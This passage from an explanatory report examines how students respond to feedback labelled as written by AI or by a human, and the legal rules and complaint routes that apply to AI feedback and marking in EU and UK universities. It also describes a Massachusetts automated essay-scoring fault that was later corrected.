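The experiment doesn't prove that a dishonest label backfires. Morris and Maes randomised the label, not whether people believed it, and asked about belief only after the tutorial. Someone who had lost interest might have written a minimal program, received a generic comment on it and concluded that no human was involved. Believers and disbelievers had similar coding experience and similar opinions of AI at the start, but they may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Morris and Maes call the finding exploratory.

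The same problem weakens the favourable result for believers. Removing sceptics only from the human-label group may have left it with more trusting or enthusiastic people than the AI group. The average of the two effects on time, weighted by the numbers of believers and disbelievers, is almost exactly zero. The human label therefore seems to have had little effect on how long people worked on average, though it may have helped some and discouraged others.

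The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Same Feedback, Different Source*, states more simply that "Perceived human presence increases effort". Morris and Maes had earlier run a pilot with 25 people. Glessmer (2026) complained on her blog that LinkedIn posts about their work greatly overstated its implications for the future of learning. The larger experiment is better evidence, but its participants were still paid volunteers whom no one was teaching.

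Morris and Maes acknowledge that students who know their teacher are more likely to believe that the teacher wrote their comments. They also warn that if teachers send AI drafts under their own names, students who suspect it might lose the motivation that a person's attention gives them. They consider an honest AI label the safer default where students would doubt a human one. This is sensible advice even though their results are uncertain, since teachers lose little by being honest if the human label brings no average gain.

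### Does a label help students find the mistakes?

One argument for disclosure is that students need to know how far to trust a comment. A label helps with this only if it makes them reject wrong comments more readily than right ones. If it just makes them doubt every comment, they will reject a lot of good advice along with the little that is wrong.

Suppose a student receives 100 AI comments over a year, and ten of them are wrong. Without a label, she follows 90% of the correct comments and 90% of the wrong ones. The table shows two ways she might respond to a label. The numbers are invented.

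| | Right comments she follows (out of 90) | Wrong comments she follows (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 81 | 9 |
| Label makes her doubt all comments equally | 63 | 7 |
| Label makes her check the comments | 78 | 3 |

If the student doubts all the AI comments equally, she avoids two wrong ones but ignores 18 right ones that she would otherwise have used. This is worthwhile only if following a wrong comment harms her more than nine times as much as missing a right one. If she checks the comments, she avoids six wrong ones and misses only three right ones. Someone worried about blind faith in AI would see a fall in average trust as progress in both cases, but the fall doesn't show whether she checked the comments or doubted them all equally.

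None of the label experiments described so far varied whether the comments were correct, so none tests the claim. A direct test would plant some mistakes in the feedback, as *Think Before You Accept* did with AI writing suggestions, and randomly tell students that the feedback came from an AI or a teacher. If the AI label reduced the share of wrong comments that students followed from 60% to 40%, and the share of right comments from 90% to 85%, it would have helped them tell wrong comments from right ones. If both shares fell equally, the label would only have made students more suspicious of the feedback as a whole.

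The closest evidence is discouraging. *Can students judge like experts?* (Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, 2026) compared experts' assessments of human and AI feedback with the opinions of 472 science and engineering students. The experts judged the two to be similar in quality. The students' ratings depended largely on how credible they thought the source was, and much less on how good the feedback was. The students probably overlap with those in the 2024 EPFL study, so this may not be independent evidence. Pedagogical quality is also broader than correctness, so a student could misjudge it and still spot a factual mistake.

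Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a similar problem. Their objectivity score, which included how factual and precise a comment was, barely changed when students learned that AI had written the comment. Students rated AI as a less credible source in general, but they didn't apply this doubt to the facts in the comments they read. The comments were on questions with a single correct solution, which Claude had been given, so there may have been few mistakes for students to find.

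A label could still make students sceptical of some kinds of comment. In a follow-up to the older essay experiment, according to Vu and colleagues, some students who thought a computer had written their feedback discounted its praise because they assumed it was programmed to praise everyone. This assumption might protect students from undeserved praise, but it would also lead them to dismiss praise they had earned.

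Disclosure may therefore need to give the student a way to check the feedback. A notice could say that the AI sometimes overlooks material in long essays, and ask her to search her own text before accepting that something is missing. In the eyewitness essay, that search would lead her to the fourth paragraph, where she discusses stress. A label that says only "Drafted by AI" doesn't help her check the criticism, though it might make her more willing to ask her teacher about it.

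### Lower ratings and the cost of concealment

Some teachers don't tell students they used AI because they expect students to value their feedback less. The rating studies suggest that these teachers are often right, but don't show that not telling students is better for them.

When disclosure lowers students' ratings of AI feedback, the lower ratings can be more accurate. A student who thinks a comment is sincere because she believes her teacher wrote it should change her mind when she learns that AI did. Students who don't know the source can also rate AI feedback too generously. In the Zurich experiment, teachers' comments improved students' arguments more than the AI's did, so a label that lowered the AI's fairness rating would have brought students' opinions closer to the results.

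The fall would be more concerning if it led students to ignore good advice. Nazaretsky told EPFL that students who don't trust AI feedback are less likely to act on it, and so less likely to improve. That is plausible, but her 2024 study collected ratings and guesses, and the experiments that tracked students' revisions give little support to her prediction. Even if disclosure did reduce effort somewhat, a university would have to weigh that loss against its duty to be honest with students. It could also try to recover the lost effort by having teachers do more of the work on feedback and tell students so.

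Students may also find out that AI use was concealed, and most label experiments can't measure the resulting harm. Vu and colleagues cite research in which people found a message less supportive if they merely suspected that AI had helped to write it. In Morris and Maes's study, those who believed the human label scored only 0.22 standard deviations higher on program complexity than the group with the AI label, which was not a statistically significant difference, while those who disbelieved it scored 0.77 lower than that group. Taken at face value, these results imply that a false claim of human authorship would lower the average once more than about 22% of students doubted it. That threshold is very rough, because belief was not randomised.

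Suspecting the source of feedback is also different from discovering it. Marie had a ChatGPT exchange in front of her, not just a feeling that her feedback sounded artificial. Morris and Maes told their participants the truth at the end of the experiment, so it couldn't show how they would have worked afterwards.

A study of how students react to discovering that AI use was hidden from them would need to begin where the earlier work ended. Researchers could tell one group from the start that AI had drafted its feedback, and let another believe until halfway through the course that a teacher had written it. After telling the second group the truth, they would compare how both groups used later feedback, including comments the teacher wrote without AI. If the second group started ignoring the teacher's own comments as well, hiding the AI would have done more harm than the earlier ratings could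 show. Such a study would deceive real students about their education, so an ethics committee might reasonably insist on volunteers and practice work. Researchers could also follow courses where students had found out by accident, though those courses might differ from others in many other ways.

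## Legal duties, appeals and who answers for mistakes

Most of the law on AI in education concerns marks and other decisions that shape a student's future, not comments. In the EU, students whose marks come from AI will gain detailed protections in December 2027. A student who gets bad AI advice on her essay, but not an AI mark, will usually have to rely on her university's rules and complaints procedure.

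### When the EU AI Act covers feedback

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and lists the uses that qualify in an annex. The entry for education, which Limante (2026) reproduces in *AI in Education*, covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including where the results help to "steer the learning process". Taken literally, this could include a lot of AI feedback, since a comment that a paragraph needs more evidence both evaluates the student's work and steers what she does next.

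In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the European Commission reads the entry more narrowly, to include only systems whose evaluations contribute to a summative decision affecting a student's educational or professional path. It excludes systems that give feedback during ongoing learning. It also excludes tools that students choose to use for themselves, unless these lead to a recognised qualification.

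In the Commission's examples, whether a tool falls within the category depends on how teachers use its output. A tool that corrects students' pronunciation is outside the category because teachers don't use it to set grades. An AI assistant that reports on each student's strengths and weaknesses after every unit is inside, even though it gives formative feedback, because the teacher also uses the reports for final grades. A department could therefore create a legal problem by using a feedback tool's comments to help set marks, even if the software stays the same.

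The Commission's guidelines are not binding. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission. A court might read the Act's words about steering learning more literally than the Commission does.

### The exception for preparatory tasks

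A system on the list can still avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk and does not materially influence a decision. The exception covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already completed, checks for patterns in past decisions, and preparation for an assessment. The Commission's examples include a program that averages a student's grades and one that flags sudden changes in a lecturer's marking for a person to investigate. A supplier that relies on the exception must document its reasons, as Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* notes.

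A suggested mark probably doesn't qualify for the exception for preparatory tasks, because it is meant to influence the final grade. The Commission's list of high-risk systems includes those that propose grades for work that counts towards a student's result. The exception also excludes systems that profile people. Profiling roughly means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance or behaviour, and the Commission expects educational systems to do this often.

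Software that writes up a teacher's spoken observations, such as Nanayakkara's at Imperial, has a stronger case for exemption because it improves the wording of a judgement the teacher has already made. An AI second marker is harder to classify. It resembles the Commission's program for flagging inconsistent marking, but that program analyses the lecturer's past grades, whereas a second marker evaluates the student's essay.

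The table applies the Commission's draft to the eyewitness essay, supposing that the student attends a university in the EU.

| AI output | Practice essay | Essay that counts towards her degree |
|---|---|---|
| Comment that her teacher reviewed | Outside | Probably outside if it plays no part in the mark, inside if it does |
| Comment that nobody reviewed | Outside | The same |
| Suggested mark | Outside if no final grade draws on it | Inside, even if her teacher checks and changes it |

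A teacher's review makes almost no difference to whether the Act treats a use of AI as high-risk. The university would have none of the high-risk duties if it sent students unreviewed AI comments on a practice essay, but it would have all of them if the AI suggested marks for the final version, even if a lecturer checked each one. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect students from decisions that could damage their prospects, but the Act offers little help to a student who wastes a week following wrong advice. NCFE's rules draw a similar line between summative and formative work.

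A different part of the Act may help a student know where feedback came from. Since August 2026, suppliers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule would cover a chatbot that gives students feedback on drafts, but it wouldn't require a teacher to disclose that he had pasted AI comments into an ordinary feedback form.

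### What the high-risk duties require, and from when

The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and disregard or override its output. A university that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about students, the university must tell them.

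Students can also ask the university to explain the AI's role in a decision and the main reasons for the outcome. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the student believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. A degree classification might qualify, but the mark for one short exercise probably would not.

These duties require a capable reviewer but, unlike the City & Guilds rule, do not explicitly require the reviewer to read every piece of work. A trained lecturer with full authority to override the AI could still approve its marks too readily, as many of the Greek teachers did with an obvious error.

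The duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the annex, including those that evaluate learning outcomes. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the oversight duties and the university's duty to inform students. It doesn't mention the right to an explanation, which is in a separate chapter of the Act. Students would probably still struggle to use that right before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rule that classifies marking tools as high-risk is not yet in force.

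If a marking tool is already on the market or in use before the new date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private college that bought a marking tool in early 2027 could go on using it for years without these duties, unless the supplier significantly changed its design. Whether the 2030 deadline applies to a state university could depend on whether it counts as a public authority.

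Institutions that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, however low the risk. The amendment weakened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

### Decisions made without a person

Data protection law instead focuses on whether a person took part in the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from making decisions about someone by automated means alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

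The UK had almost the same rule until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a more permissive one. Organisations can now make most such decisions automatically if they tell people about them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information. A British university therefore has more freedom under data protection law to automate marking, although exam regulation and its own policies may still forbid it.

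UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". EU guidance on the GDPR similarly requires the reviewer to consider the relevant information and have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token approval doesn't count. A lecturer who reads the essay and regularly changes the AI's suggested marks would probably pass this test, even if the suggestions had some influence, but one who clicks "Confirm" without opening the essay would probably fail it.

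The cases in between are less certain. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated credit score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A student in the EU could argue by analogy that an AI's suggested mark was the real decision because her lecturers almost always accepted its suggestions. The analogy is imperfect because one company produced the credit score and another acted on it, whereas a university might both produce the suggested mark and act on it. But a record showing that staff accepted 99% of the suggested marks would help her argument.

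A comment without a mark usually falls outside these rules because it doesn't decide anything. If the AI wrongly tells the psychology student that she ignored research on stress, she can disregard the criticism and her degree is unaffected. This would change if the university used the comment to make an important decision, such as whether she could progress to the next year. A practice mark that never counts may also have too little effect for the rules to apply.

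Other parts of data protection law still cover comments. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A student can therefore ask for a copy of the comments on her work, which may include AI drafts that her university has kept. The university must also tell students in general terms what it does with their data and who receives it, which matters if staff upload essays to an outside company.

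The court added that a comment could be inaccurate if it did not record what the examiner thought of the answer. A student might use this to challenge an AI comment that her teacher had approved without considering it, since the comment would not record his opinion. The court was not considering AI, and the argument seems to be untested.

### Academic judgement in UK complaints

The OIA, the student complaints ombudsman for England and Wales, cannot overturn academic judgement. Wonkhe quotes the Higher Education Act 2004, which excludes a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". The OIA defines this as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, so a decision does not qualify merely because an academic made it.

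The OIA can still examine the facts and whether the university followed a fair process. For example, it can check whether the right person marked an essay and whether the university followed its own rules, but it can't decide that the essay deserved 68 instead of 58.

The MBA student's complaint about their dissertation feedback involved both sides of this division. Whether AI had written part of the feedback was a question of fact, and the marker's account outweighed the detector's result. According to the OIA, the university had also compared the sections the detector attributed to AI with those it attributed to a person, and found no noticeable difference in tone or style.

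The complaint that the feedback was too generic failed because the OIA treated it as a challenge to the marker's academic judgement, which it couldn't consider. It did check the process, and found that the university had followed its marking and moderation procedures. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe that AI marking could weaken the protection that academic judgement gives universities. In his view, the protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed an opinion. Students can't dispute that opinion, but they can dispute whether anybody formed one, because "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact. The marker in the MBA case could say that no AI was involved. Markers at a university that builds AI into its marking can't say that, so Dickinson expects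 the university's defence to change.

This account of the risk is persuasive, but it is a prediction. When the OIA published its guidance on AI complaints, it said it had reviewed only a small number, almost all about students accused of misconduct. The MBA case doesn't settle the point either, since the OIA accepted that the marker had not used AI. A lecturer who uses AI can also still exercise academic judgement by reading the essay and forming an opinion of it.

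It is difficult for a lecturer to prove that he used his own judgement when reviewing AI-generated feedback. If he made dated notes before opening the AI's draft, he could show what he thought and when. Without such notes, the software's records might count against him, for example if they showed that he approved 40 sets of comments in ten minutes. Double marking would help if the second marker worked independently, but much less if both markers started from the same AI draft.

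LSE's *AI-assisted marking and feedback* (2025) forbids staff to use AI in place of the first marker's academic judgement or a second marker. This rule strengthens the university's position in a dispute only if the university can show that its staff followed it.

The student with the eyewitness essay could run into the same limits. Anyone can check whether her fourth paragraph discusses research on stress, but judging whether it discusses that research well enough requires a psychologist. She would have a better chance if she complained that the feedback overlooked the paragraph than if she complained that it undervalued her argument. If the OIA agreed with her, it could recommend that the university look at the essay again, but it would not award a new mark itself.

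A student who learns about AI use late may also miss the appeal deadline. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman's *Decision Report 202503342* (2026) describes how the University of Glasgow refused to consider a former student's appeal because they had already graduated. The case summary does not mention AI. Glasgow's rules normally bar appeals after graduation but allow exceptions, such as when there is evidence that the examination board's conduct was defective. A graduate who discovered that nobody had read their dissertation would presumably need a similar exception.

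### How Massachusetts corrected about 1,400 essays

In 2025 a primary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some of her pupils' scores on the MCAS, the state's standardised tests, did not match their essays. An automated system had scored the essays. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), published by Boston.com, reports that the teacher told her principal and district leaders in mid-July. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three essays. She thought one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

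The state's education department, DESE, had sent preliminary results to districts and given them time to report problems before families received the full results. Its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated once it heard about the errors and had the affected essays rescored. DESE also reported a further check of how scores were distributed in randomly selected batches. It resolved the problem in early August and blamed a temporary technical fault.

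The fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, in 145 districts. DESE described this as an average of one or two students per district, but these figures work out to nearly ten essays per district.

DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* explains that in grades 3 to 8, the automated system gives the first score and trained people check 10% of responses, so some scores were already being checked. If the 1,400 essays were all in those grades and the checks were random, people would have checked about 140 of them. It is unclear why these checks did not reveal the problem before the teacher did. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% might not yet be enough for high-stakes results. In grade 10, a person and the automated system both score every essay, so a mistaken zero would be much easier to notice.

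The errors were unusually easy to spot because a teacher who sees a good essay scored zero has an obvious reason to object. A one-point error or a plausible but mistaken comment might have gone unreported. It also helped that someone outside the scoring process could see both the essays and the scores while there was still time to change the scores.

The most useful part of the response was the search for other affected students. An ordinary appeal might have corrected three essays in Lowell and left the rest alone. Universities could run the same kind of search for errors in comments as well as marks. If the psychology student shows that the AI missed her fourth paragraph, her department should check whether the tool also failed to read parts of her classmates' essays. The department could then correct those mistakes without waiting for each student to complain.

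### Approving a tool again after an update

A supplier may change an AI tool a few months after a university has carefully tested and approved it. To address this, Biranchi Poudyal proposes in Internet Policy Review that universities should renew their approval after certain updates.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that has already passed the required assessment must be assessed again if it is substantially modified, unless the system keeps learning and the supplier planned and documented the change in advance. A university can also take on the duties of a supplier if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A department that starts using a general-purpose chatbot to propose marks that count might therefore become responsible for much more than checking the output.

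Under Poudyal's proposal, the academics responsible for assessment would decide whether the earlier approval still holds. Technical and purchasing staff would provide most of the evidence about what had changed, and students could help identify harmful effects. Each approval would apply to a particular activity, and a named person would be responsible for reconsidering it. A university that had approved a tool for commenting on practice essays would need to approve it separately for final-year dissertations.

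Poudyal's proposal works best for visible changes in what a tool does, such as a new button that proposes grades. But a supplier can replace the underlying model while the tool looks the same. The new model might make fewer mistakes overall but treat English learners differently, or write comments so long that lecturers stop checking them. His list of specific changes doesn't clearly cover this, although he also wants fresh approval whenever an update materially changes a tool's influence on assessment.

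A full committee review after every such update would be slow and might discourage departments from adopting better models. A department could instead keep a fixed set of essays whose strengths and faults it already knows, run them through each new version, and compare the new comments with the old ones. It would hold a full review only if the comments had changed in ways that mattered. For this to work, the contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available during testing. A lecturer who uses a public chatbot on a personal account will rarely have either assurance.
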